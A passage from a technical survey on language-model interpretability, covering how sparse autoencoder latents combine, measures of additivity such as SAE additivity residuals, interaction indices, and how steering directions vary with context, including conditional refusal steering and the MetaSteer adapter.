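The experiment is therefore good evidence against reading the set of active latents as a stable list of concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts interact in the underlying activations. An additive shift for "yellow" could push a "shovel" latent below its threshold without changing the model's direction for "shovel".

Bolik and colleagues also tested whether overlap between sets of active latents matches human judgements of similarity better than the angle between activations does. Overlap did slightly worse than the angle at grouping words into categories such as birds. Within categories, overlap had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how typical each example is (people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance).

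### Concepts that need several dimensions

A group of latents can also represent a single concept that doesn't lie along a line. The days of the week form a circle in some models, and each day might have its own latent. A list of these latents wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a feature is more than a combination of simpler ones. A feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

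- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts are never active at the same time. A set of separate directions for different dog breeds would fit this case.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent or makes one of them often zero. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

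Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. A value near zero means that some rotation makes them almost independent. The mixture index measures how often the feature $f$ is close to zero along some direction, after a shift:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\;P\!\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right).$$

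The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line or plane. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

Irreducibility is different from interaction between concepts. In the worked example with a conjunctive direction, three of the four group means have a third coordinate of zero, so the mixture index is at least 0.75 if the groups are equally common and we ignore scatter. For seven equally common days of the week evenly spaced on a circle, a narrow band contains at most two days, so the index is about 0.29. The conjunctive example therefore looks much more like a set of simpler features than the days of the week do.

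Engels and colleagues also keep the assumption that separate features add, changing only the shape of each feature. They describe an activation as a sum of many sparse features, each in its own small subspace and nearly orthogonal to the others.

Their search for these features uses an SAE's decoder directions:

1. Group latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity, so that similar directions end up in the same cluster.
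2. Rebuild the activations using only the latents in one cluster.
3. Plot the main axes of variation of these reconstructions, or compute the two indices, to look for irreducible features.

The pressure for sparsity that produces splitting also lets clustering find circular features. Two latents that span the plane of a circle would both have to be active for most points on the circle. An SAE can use fewer active latents per point by learning many directions around the circle, each covering a short arc. With one latent for each day of the week, neighbouring directions in the plane would have a cosine of about 0.62, so clustering can group them.

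The search found circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Latents that look like separate concepts can therefore be parts of one feature. The method may miss features whose latents don't form a tight cluster.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether language models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems that involve counting forward from a day or month, then intervened on the circular representations. The results supported the claim that the models compute with them. PolySAE's interaction terms still lack this kind of causal evidence.

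Counting forward on a circle may itself require an interaction. If $\alpha$ is the angle for the starting day and $\beta$ the angle for the number of days to add, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The answer's coordinates depend on products of the inputs' coordinates, so adding the two input vectors isn't enough to compute the answer. A model could store each quantity as a feature that adds to the others and still need a nonlinear step to combine them.

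## Measuring how features combine in the model's output

Two features can add exactly in an activation and still interact in their effect on the model's output, because the later layers are nonlinear. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates this by splitting the vector that a single latent contributes into a part along a chosen axis and a part at right angles to it. The study removed each part separately, then the whole vector, and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. For 50 important latents in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the parts separately raised the error by a total of 0.727, while removing the whole vectors, one latent at a time, raised it by 0.825. In Pythia-6.9B, the corresponding increases were 2.231 and 1.992.

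Koromilas and colleagues' PolySAE builds interactions into the SAE's decoder. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) keep an ordinary SAE and look for interactions in the language model's output.

### Keeping and removing latents

Their measurements use *logits*, the scores a model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The method has six steps:

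1. Run the model on a prompt and pick the 16 most active latents at one layer and token.
2. Draw a random subset $S$ of the 16, keeping each latent with a probability of one half. Subtract the contributions of the other latents from the activation and leave everything else in place.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the response $g(S)$, such as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of a wrong one.
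4. Repeat this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.
5. Use 256 of these subsets to fit a first-order model, which has a constant and one effect per latent. Then fit a pairwise model, which adds a term for each of the 120 pairs.
6. Predict the responses for the other 128 subsets with each model, and divide the mean squared error by the variance of the responses.

The results are the *SAE additivity residuals* $\text{SAR}_1$ and $\text{SAR}_2$, the shares of variance that the first-order and pairwise models, respectively, leave unexplained. Step 2 keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gives the original activation. As a result, $g$ describes the language model itself rather than the SAE's approximation of it.

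For latents $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ that contains neither, the pairwise difference is

$$\Delta_{ij}\,g(S)=g(S\cup\{i,j\})-g(S\cup\{i\})-g(S\cup\{j\})+g(S).$$

This is the same contrast as the interaction vector $w$, applied to one number instead of a vector.

Suppose there are only two latents, A and B, and the response is 0 with neither, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone and 5 with both. The pairwise difference is $5-2-1+0=2$. The best first-order model gives A an effect of 3 and B an effect of 2, and predicts −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Every prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The variance of the responses is 3.5, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is about 0.07. The pairwise model fits all four responses exactly, so $\text{SAR}_2$ is zero.

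The interaction in this example is as large as A's effect on its own, yet the first-order model explains 93 percent of the variance and puts the four combinations in the right order. A dominant latent can make an interaction even harder to detect. Suppose B and C form a perfect AND, raising the response by 2 only when both are present, and a third latent raises it by 10 regardless of B and C. $\text{SAR}_1$ is then about 0.01. A low $\text{SAR}_1$ means adding individual effects predicts most of the variation across these subsets, but an important pair may still interact.

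With 16 latents, the difference for a pair can also depend on which of the other 14 are present. The pairwise model captures only the average difference. If two latents reinforce each other in half of the subsets of the other 14 and weaken each other equally in the other half, the average is zero and their interaction remains in $\text{SAR}_2$.

### Removing one component at a time

An experiment that takes less compute removes one component at a time and measures how much the response drops. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why this can mislead. Suppose the response is 1 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. If both are present, removing either one lowers the response by 1, so the separate drops add up to 2 even though the full response is only 1. If both are absent, restoring just one does nothing. For an OR, where either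 component is enough, removing one when both are present does nothing, but restoring one when both are absent brings back the full response.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third kind of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs can be found by either removal or restoration. It proves that removal finds all the inputs of an AND but can miss inputs of an OR, and that restoration can miss inputs of an AND. With random subsets, there is no need to choose between removal and restoration, because each component is tested with various others present and absent.

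OR-like arrangements occur in language models. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads replace part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup heads replaced about 70 percent of it, so removing the original head revealed only about 30 percent of its contribution.

How to interpret a joint effect also depends on whether the experiment removes features or adds them. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of biological cells, reports earlier tests on 20 pairs of related SAE latents. Removing both latents always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper interprets this as redundancy. However, an AND gate would also give a ratio below 1, while two latents that were perfect backups for each other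 would give a ratio above 1, since removing either alone would have no effect.

### Interaction indices

The same pairwise difference appears in cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the latents are the players and $g(S)$ is what team $S$ wins. An *interaction index* averages a pair's differences over the possible sets of other players, and indices differ in how they weight those sets. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) averages over random orderings of the players, taking the difference at the set of players who come before both members of the pair. With 16 players, this gives one eighth of the total weight to the case where the other 14 are all absent. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead fits a pairwise model to the whole game, giving the most weight to very small and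 very large teams and requiring an exact fit for the empty and full teams. Weighting all teams equally gives another index, Faith-Banzhaf, which matches the pairwise terms that Ma and colleagues estimate. It gives the case where the other 14 are absent only 1/16,384 of the total weight. The choice of index can change the result, as in Tsai and colleagues' example where each of 11 people contributes 1 to a task, every pair loses 0.2 through friction, and nobody can achieve anything alone. The Shapley-Taylor index is zero for every person and every pair, while Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair. These indices assign credit to particular latents and pairs, whereas SAR measures how much variation remains after the best fit of a given order.

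### Mostly additive effects in later layers

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours, giving 18 settings: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying who received something, and comparing numbers. They took the latents from a layer roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model.

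The median $\text{SAR}_1$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so individual effects typically explained 92 to 98 percent of the variance. First-order models also ranked the held-out subsets well; their average rank correlation with the true responses was 0.9782 (1 is a perfect ordering). These results are strong evidence that the latents' effects add, because removing several of the most active latents at once is a substantial change.

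Adding pairwise terms raised the average rank correlation to 0.9959 and improved it in all 18 settings. The benefit was clearer when the researchers used each model to pick the subset with the highest response. On average, the first-order model's choice produced a response that was below the best one by 2.7 percent of the full range, compared with 0.5 percent for the pairwise model's choice.

A model with 120 extra terms might do better just because it is more flexible. To check this, the researchers replaced the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. The pairwise model did better than the typical triple model in every setting, so its improvement does not come from added flexibility alone.

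The exact residuals are less certain than the rankings. For the same prompt, drawing new random subsets typically changed the estimate of $\text{SAR}_1$ by about 14 percent but the first-order rank correlation by only 0.4 percent. The researchers do not treat their fitted $\text{SAR}_2$ as a precise estimate because they fit the pairwise model's 137 coefficients using only 256 subsets.

$\text{SAR}_1$ also depends on the size of the intervention. In eight of nine settings, it fell when the researchers removed only half of each contribution. We would expect this because a smooth nonlinear function is almost linear over a small range. In a smaller model, Gemma-3 1B, $\text{SAR}_1$ for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 with 6 latents to 0.087 with 20. An explanation that lists more latents may therefore predict their joint effect less well.

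A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee additive effects either. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with how often the first-order model wrongly predicted whether removing latents would raise or lower the response. The correlations for $\text{SAR}_1$ were 0.27 to 0.43, but the comparison favours $\text{SAR}_1$ because it is calculated from the errors of the same first-order model.

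### The same subspace in other coordinates

The low residuals could mean that SAE latents are good units for describing the model's behaviour, or just that the later layers respond almost linearly to any change of this kind. To separate these explanations, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same subspace and have the same sum. With only three contributions $a$, $b$ and $c$, one such replacement is

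$$\tfrac13(-a+2b+2c),\qquad \tfrac13(2a-b+2c),\qquad \tfrac13(2a+2b-c),$$

which also add up to $a+b+c$.

The original latents had a lower median $\text{SAR}_1$ than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the original latents and 0.120 for the mixtures. For comparing numbers in the same model, the medians were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.066. The additivity therefore depends partly on the choice of latents.

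The mixtures also push the model into less natural states. Keeping only the first mixture above gives $a$ a negative strength, which an SAE latent never has, and keeping only the last two gives $a$ four thirds of its original strength. Some of the gap could come from later layers responding less linearly to these activations. A control that kept every latent's strength between zero and its original value would help test this.

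### Residuals at different depths

The main results come from fairly late layers, and earlier layers were much less additive. The table gives the median $\text{SAR}_1$ at the earliest and latest layers tested.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layers 9 and 29 | Mistral-7B, layers 8 and 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layers 8 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.112 → 0.012 | 0.177 → 0.020 | 0.200 → 0.256 |
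| Recalling a fact | 0.172 → 0.076 | 0.266 → 0.055 | 0.282 → 0.092 |
| Identifying the recipient | 0.226 → 0.073 | 0.127 → 0.015 | 0.215 → 0.177 |

$\text{SAR}_1$ fell in eight of the nine comparisons. Pairs could explain a larger share of the first-order residual in all nine, so the interactions that remained in later layers were also simpler.

One explanation is that later SAEs divide activations into units that are closer to the model's final decision. Another is that fewer nonlinear steps remain between a later layer and the output, so any two vectors have less opportunity to interact. The mixtures' $\text{SAR}_1$ also fell in eight of nine comparisons, which supports the second explanation. But the original latents had a lower $\text{SAR}_1$ than the mixtures in all 33 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, so depth doesn't explain all of the latents' advantage.

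The trend isn't uniform. For number comparison in Llama, $\text{SAR}_1$ fell from 0.323 at layer 8 to 0.056 at layer 21, the layer used in the main experiment, then rose to 0.215 at layer 27. A claim that latents have additive effects therefore needs to specify the layer as well as the model and behaviour.

### Combining steering directions

Addition worked much less well when the researchers combined steering directions. The directions came from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which selects the latent in each layer whose activity correlates best with correct answers. It then steers the model by adding that latent's decoder direction, scaled by the latent's average strength when the model answers correctly.

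Ma and colleagues took 16 of these directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer between 12 and 30. They tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. The response $g(S)$ was Llama's accuracy with the directions in $S$ added. They fitted the models to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

| Model | Variance unexplained | Rank correlation |
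|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Pairwise | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Testing each direction separately and adding up the gains would often lead to the wrong combination. Accounting for pairs explains considerably more of the variance, but more than a third remains unexplained.

Steering was less additive than removal, possibly because a direction added at layer 12 changes the activations that all later directions act on, whereas the removal experiments changed only one layer. The individual effects may also have been small. SAR is a share of the total variance, so weak individual effects make the same interactions look larger. When Cho and colleagues kept only the directions that improved on the unsteered model, just 5 of 31 layers remained for MMLU-Pro on Llama-3.1 8B.

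The results also varied widely by subject. The first-order rank correlation was 0.87 for engineering but only 0.31 for physics. Adding pairs raised the correlation in ten subjects and lowered it in four, including law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so one changed answer moved accuracy by a percentage point, and the pairwise model may have fitted chance patterns.

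### How the output scale creates interactions

The removal experiments measured logits or differences between them, but the steering experiment measured accuracy. This difference alone can create an interaction. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are −4 with neither of two features, −2 with either one and 0 with both. On this scale the features add exactly, since $0-(-2)-(-2)+(-4)=0$. The matching probabilities are about 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.500, and their contrast is

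$$0.500-0.119-0.119+0.018\approx 0.28.$$

The second feature raises the probability by 10 percentage points when the first is absent and by 38 when it is present, because the curve from log-odds to probability is steeper near one half. If the log-odds are instead 0 with neither feature, 2 with either one and 4 with both, the effects still add in log-odds, but the contrast in probabilities is −0.28, so each feature appears to weaken the other's effect. Effects can also add in probability but not in log-odds. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 add exactly, but the corresponding log-odds have a contrast of about −0.5.

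*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" and uses "conceptual" only for interactions that are present before the conversion to probabilities.

Accuracy can distort additive effects even more, because it records only whether the correct option wins. With ten options, an answer can win with a probability well below one half. If the correct option in the first example wins whenever its log-odds exceed −1, the model is right only when both features are present, so two additive features look like an AND. With a cut-off of −3, they look like an OR. Averaging over many questions smooths out these steps but doesn't necessarily make the effects additive again. Some of the interaction in the MMLU-Pro experiment could therefore come from using accuracy as the score. Scoring the same runs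 by the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the other options would help to show how much.

The choice of scale has affected conclusions about where models store facts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) copied activations between runs of GPT-2 XL to find which tokens mattered for recalling a fact. The last token of the subject's name had a relative importance of 4.33 when measured by probability but 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

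Statisticians faced this problem much earlier. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study of lung cancer in which the risk relative to people with neither risk factor was 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 for people with both. The joint figure would be 30.9 if the risks added and 221 if they multiplied. The observed risk is a little above the additive figure, though not significantly, and far below the multiplicative one. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction *removable* if some change of scale makes the effects add, but they warn against choosing a scale that nobody can interpret.

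An interaction is not removable if one factor reverses the effect of the other, because any scale that preserves the order of the responses also preserves the reversal. For example, adding "not" to a statement reverses how the correct verdict depends on whether the original statement is true.

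## Steering directions that depend on context

Steering normally adds the same vector to every prompt. In Ma and colleagues' MMLU-Pro experiment, the benefit of one steering direction depended on which others were in use, and it could also depend on the prompt's text. If the vector that best promotes a concept changes with the rest of the prompt, a list with one direction per concept isn't enough to control a model well. But a change in the best vector doesn't prove that the concept interacts with another one.

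### The best direction in each context

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) computed the best direction separately for each context. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to a list of tokens for that concept. To make the lists for 50 concepts, they had GPT-4.1-mini complete the same sentence openings with and without each concept. Each list contains every token that appeared in the completions with the concept but never in those without it.

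Adding a small vector $v$ to an activation changes the logits by about $Jv$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation's coordinates. It differs from one activation to another because the later layers are nonlinear. The change in the concept's total probability is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r,Jv),$$

where $r$ is 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

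Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how much moving along $v$ changes the output, and alignment is how well that change favours the listed tokens. Responsiveness doesn't depend on $v$. It equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the total probability of the listed tokens, so it is 0.5 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.03 when $P$ is 0.001. The same vector can therefore be about 16 times less effective in a context where the concept would be out of place, even with the same capacity and alignment.

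The locally best direction is the one with the highest alignment. Finding it is a regression problem with the solution

$$v^*\propto(G+\lambda I)^{-1}J^\top F r,\qquad F=\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top,\qquad G=J^\top FJ.$$

The matrix $F$ converts changes in logits into changes in probability, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the solution stable.

Shafran and Geva computed this direction in eight neutral texts, at up to 16 tokens per text and five depths, for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly orthogonal. They aligned more in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most models.

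Two different directions could still have the same effect, so the researchers also applied each direction in contexts it wasn't computed for. In a new context, a direction achieved roughly 10 to 40 percent of the alignment that the context's own best direction did. This fell below 10 percent in early layers and never exceeded 40 percent in later ones.

These percentages don't show how well one shared vector could do, because each transferred direction was tuned to a single context. Suppose the list for refusal contains only "cannot" and "won't", and the activation has two coordinates, each equal to the logit of one of these tokens. The unit vector that promotes refusal most is $(1,0)$ where only "cannot" is plausible and $(0,1)$ where only "won't" is plausible. Neither promotes refusal in the other's context, but $(0.71,0.71)$ achieves 71 percent of the best possible effect in both, with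 perfect alignment. This example involves no interaction, since the logits depend linearly on the activation.

Shafran and Geva's results suggest that a better shared vector can improve steering. They averaged $G$ over many texts and positions, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, and trained linear probes restricted to that subspace. The median improvement in steering scores over ordinary probes ranged from 17 percent in Llama to 118 percent in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Each of these probes is still one fixed vector, so ordinary probes must have failed partly because they were poor vectors for steering.

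The effect of a steering vector also depends on where one adds it. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a difference-in-means vector for green had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last token. Adding it at "green" had 3.2 times the estimated effect on the answer. In a broader test on 16,000 web texts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent and low responsiveness by 95 percent. Low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept.

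### When one vector is enough

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) that a useful single vector often exists but can take a lot of effort to find. They studied 20 behaviours, such as being humorous or constantly mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. For each behaviour, they wrote a definition and had a language model produce five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. For every combination of instruction pair and question, they took the difference between activations with and without the behaviour, then averaged the 500 differences to get the steering vector.

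They then searched for the best layer and steering strength. A language model rated the outputs for the behaviour and for coherence, each out of 100, and the score was the average of these ratings. The best layer varied by behaviour, so using one layer for every concept can make steering look less effective than it is. Steering was more likely to work at layers where the difference vectors agreed closely just before the answer began. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the closest agreement cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95 percent of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2.

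In Gemma 3 27B, the best steering settings average 87.2 across the 20 behaviours. The best of the five instructions, used as an ordinary prompt, averages 89.3. Choosing the best option after seeing the scores raises both figures, but a single vector can clearly come close to prompting.

It does so even though the direction changes with the question. Each question gives the behaviour its own conditional direction, and the difference between two questions' directions is an interaction vector, with the choice of question as the second concept. Robertson and colleagues rescaled the differences to length one and split their variation into three parts:

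| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Question | 42% |
| Instruction pair | 16% |
| Particular combination of question and instruction pair | 42% |

The shares were similar in all three models, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters. Robertson and colleagues call the last part an interaction, but it also includes noise because they had only one pair of answers per combination. Each question's average is taken over only five differences, so if the last part were all noise, that noise would account for about 10 of the 42 percentage points attributed to the question, leaving most of the question effect.

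The researchers tried to remove this effect by building the vector in other ways, which they tested on eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Giving less weight to inconsistent instruction pairs raised the score by 0.1 points, and dropping the least consistent pair lowered it by 0.7. Steering along the main axis of variation between questions lowered it by 18.8, because that axis was nearly orthogonal to the original vector. They conclude that no single vector can remove the variation. This is true in the narrow sense that one vector can't equal several different ones, but one vector may still work well enough for all the questions.

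To estimate how much the rotation matters, they compute *granularity*, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same question divided by the average cosine over all pairs of difference vectors. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (correlation −0.46), but there were many exceptions. For example, in Llama 3.3 70B, the behaviour of dwelling on darkness had the highest granularity, 1.23, and scored 81.7, while "evil" had a granularity of 1.19 and scored 59.9.

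Some failures were easier to fix. A few unusually long difference vectors dominated the average for the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 3 27B, and rescaling every difference to the same length before averaging raised the score by 6.5 points. Poor steering can therefore result from how researchers average their examples, even when the concept's direction is fairly stable.

### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

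In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why steering varies between texts while still assuming that concept directions are fixed and add together. Their explanation relies on overlap between these directions. For a given text, they define the *axis* as the difference between a representation that fluently expresses the target concept and the current representation. Several concepts contribute to the axis, and any parts of their contributions at right angles to it must cancel out.

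Suppose that in one text the target concept contributes $(1,1)$, a competing concept $(1,-1)$ and a third concept $(1,0)$. The vertical parts cancel and the sum is $(3,0)$, so this text's axis is horizontal. A steering vector built from many texts will usually point slightly away from that axis. The vectors $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ are at the same angle to it, but the first is tilted towards the target concept's contribution and the second towards the competing concept's.

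In a higher-dimensional space, a steering vector can deviate from the axis in many directions. Gao and colleagues summarise these deviations with a two-dimensional *normal plane* at right angles to the axis. *Sensitive sectors* are the parts of this plane whose directions help activate the concept.

The difference vector doesn't reveal the sensitive sectors, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. In the example, $(3,0)$ could also consist of 1.5 times each of the first two contributions, or three times the third with no target concept. Gao and colleagues prove that this ambiguity always occurs when there are more concept directions than dimensions. They also argue that the size of a vector's deviation in the normal plane is predictable, even though the favourable sector is not.

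To look for the cylinder, they optimised steering vectors for a single text at 20 length limits. They used the main axis of variation among these vectors as the cylinder's axis and the next two axes to define the normal plane. They then moved around the cylinder and measured a loss that falls as the target sentence becomes more likely. In their main example, the low-loss and high-loss regions stayed in much the same place at successive steps along the axis.

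They also ran three tests on concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, using two layers each of Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat:

- They shrank the part of each steering vector at right angles to the text's axis. With more of this part left in, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the output also became incoherent sooner.
- They fitted the effect of steering to a product of powers of the sine and cosine of the angle between the steering vector and the axis. As they varied the total power, the best correlation had a single peak, as the hypothesis predicts.
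- They compared pairs of texts. The similarity of their difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity of the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared.

These results fit the hypothesis, but simpler explanations predict much the same results. A smooth loss usually falls on one side of a point and rises on the other, so stable sectors don't require a special geometry. Shrinking the sideways part also shortens the steering vector, so both the concept and the incoherence should appear later. A random sideways vector of the same length would be a useful control. The curve fit allows the exponents to vary, and the lack of correlation in the last test could result from noisy measurements.

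Even if the cylinder hypothesis is wrong, it shows that steering can affect texts differently when every interaction vector is zero, as long as the texts contain different mixtures of overlapping concepts.

### Adding a condition with a rule

Engineers can also make the intervention itself depend on the prompt. Bruce Lee, Padhi and colleagues did this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Their method uses a behaviour vector $v$, for example for refusal, and a condition vector $c$, for example for harmful requests. It works in three steps:

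1. Build each vector from contrasting examples, such as refusals and compliant answers for $v$, and harmful and harmless prompts for $c$.
2. While the model reads a new prompt, calculate how closely its activation $h$ at a chosen layer matches $c$.
3. If the match exceeds a threshold $\theta$, add the behaviour vector at the chosen steering layers. Otherwise, leave the activations alone.

In symbols, with $s$ for the match and $\alpha$ for the steering strength, an activation at a steering layer becomes

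$$h'=\begin{cases}h+\alpha v&\text{if }s>\theta\\h&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With this rule, models refused harmful requests more often while still answering most harmless ones. Robertson and colleagues note that the work mostly used fixed intervention settings, so a wider search might improve the results.

The engineer's threshold computes the conjunction, so the rule can succeed even if the model has no conjunctive direction for "harmful and refusing". The condition only has to be readable from the model's activations. Suppose harmful prompts have the activation $(1,0)$, harmless ones have $(0,0)$, and refusal adds $(0,1)$ to either. The two concepts add exactly, yet a threshold of 0.5 on the first coordinate is enough to steer only the harmful prompts. The method also adds the same refusal vector for every prompt that meets the condition, so its success is, if anything, evidence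 that one vector works across those prompts.

### MetaSteer

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, let training determine how the intervention varies with context. An attention head computes its score for two tokens from a query vector at one and a key vector at the other, and it copies a value vector through an output matrix. MetaSteer changes the query, key, value and output matrices in each layer by adding a low-rank adapter to each:

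$$\widetilde W=W+\lambda AB^\top.$$

Training changes only the matrices $A$ and $B$, which are much smaller than $W$. Each training example has two responses to the same instruction, one preferred and one dispreferred for a given steering concept. Direct preference optimization makes the preferred response more likely relative to the dispreferred one than it was under the original model. One adapter serves all concepts, and its weights stay fixed after training.

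The adapter's effect still depends on the context. For a query $q_i$ at one token and a key $k_j$ at another, a single head's attention score changes by

$$\delta_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot\Delta k_j+\Delta q_i\cdot k_j+\Delta q_i\cdot\Delta k_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Delta q_i$ and $\Delta k_j$ are the adapter's changes to the query and key and $d$ is their dimension. Every term multiplies something at one token by something at the other, so the same adapter can shift an activation differently when the surrounding words change.

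Jafari and colleagues tested the adapter on concepts outside its training data, without further training. The table compares it with the best reference method for each benchmark. For AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, that method is prompting. CLaS-Bench tests whether a model can be steered to answer in a chosen language, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | AxBench, reference → MetaSteer | CLaS-Bench, reference → MetaSteer |
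|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 → 1.62 | 67.8 → 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 → 1.55 | 84.5 → 87.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 → 1.51 | 81.1 → 85.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 → 1.52 | 94.0 → 94.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 → 1.57 | 62.6 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 → 1.59 | 80.4 → 81.6 |

MetaSteer did better in all 12 comparisons, although the gains were small in some of the larger models. On a third benchmark, which asks models to display personality traits, it scored higher in three of six models, and the two methods' scores never differed by more than 0.05. The AxBench result needs some caution because the training data come from the same research group as the benchmark. The adapter had trained on the same kind of task, though not on the same concepts.

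These results show that the trained adapter is useful, but not that its advantage comes from context dependence. Since the same weights serve every concept, the model has to get the target concept from its input. The adapter may mainly teach the model to follow such requests more reliably. A fixed vector for each concept, trained on the same preferences, would be a more informative baseline.

The researchers also compared the adapter's average shift for each concept with an ordinary steering vector, and the match was closer for some concepts than for others. Jafari and colleagues note that a poor match doesn't rule out a different fixed direction. An average can hide variation between contexts, so a good match doesn't prove that the shift is constant.

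As with conditional steering, the intervention itself can create the interaction between concepts. Training the adapter changes how the model computes its activations, so a conjunctive direction found with the adapter in place may not exist in the original model.

### Other explanations for a changing direction

The best steering direction might change with context, for example because concepts interact or because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the output score is $x_1x_2$, the product of two activation coordinates. The direction that raises the score fastest is $(0,1)$ at $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$ at $(0,3)$. These directions are 90 degrees apart, even if every concept shifts the activation by the same vector in both contexts.

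Shafran and Geva's directions can't rule out this explanation because they don't measure how the activation shifts when the concept appears in the text. They are computed from the derivatives of the later layers and the current output probabilities, so they only show how to change the output from a particular activation.

Noise can also make a stable direction seem to change. Suppose two vectors estimated from separate samples of the same context have a cosine of 0.5, and vectors from two different contexts have a cosine of 0.4. If the errors are independent and equally large in both contexts, the true directions have a cosine of about $0.4/0.5=0.8$, so most of the apparent rotation is noise. Noise matters more for Robertson and colleagues' individual difference vectors, which each come from one pair of answers, than for Shafran and Geva's directions, which they calculated from derivatives.

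Finally, one label may cover several concepts. A joke about taxes and a joke about cats both count as humorous, but they use different words and perhaps different kinds of humour. The direction for "humorous" could change with the question because the mix of narrower concepts changes, even if the direction for each of those concepts stays the same. Shafran and Geva's token lists have a similar problem, since different tokens on a list are plausible in different contexts. Echo features, which represent the same concept in different roles, could produce the same effect.

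| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear later layers | The concept shifts activations by the same vector in both contexts, but adding that vector affects the output differently |
| Noisy estimates | Vectors from separate samples of one context differ as much as vectors from different contexts |
| A label that covers several concepts | Each narrower concept has a stable direction, and changing their proportions reproduces the shift |
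| Interacting concepts | The direction of a narrowly defined concept changes in the same way whenever a particular second concept is present, including in new texts |

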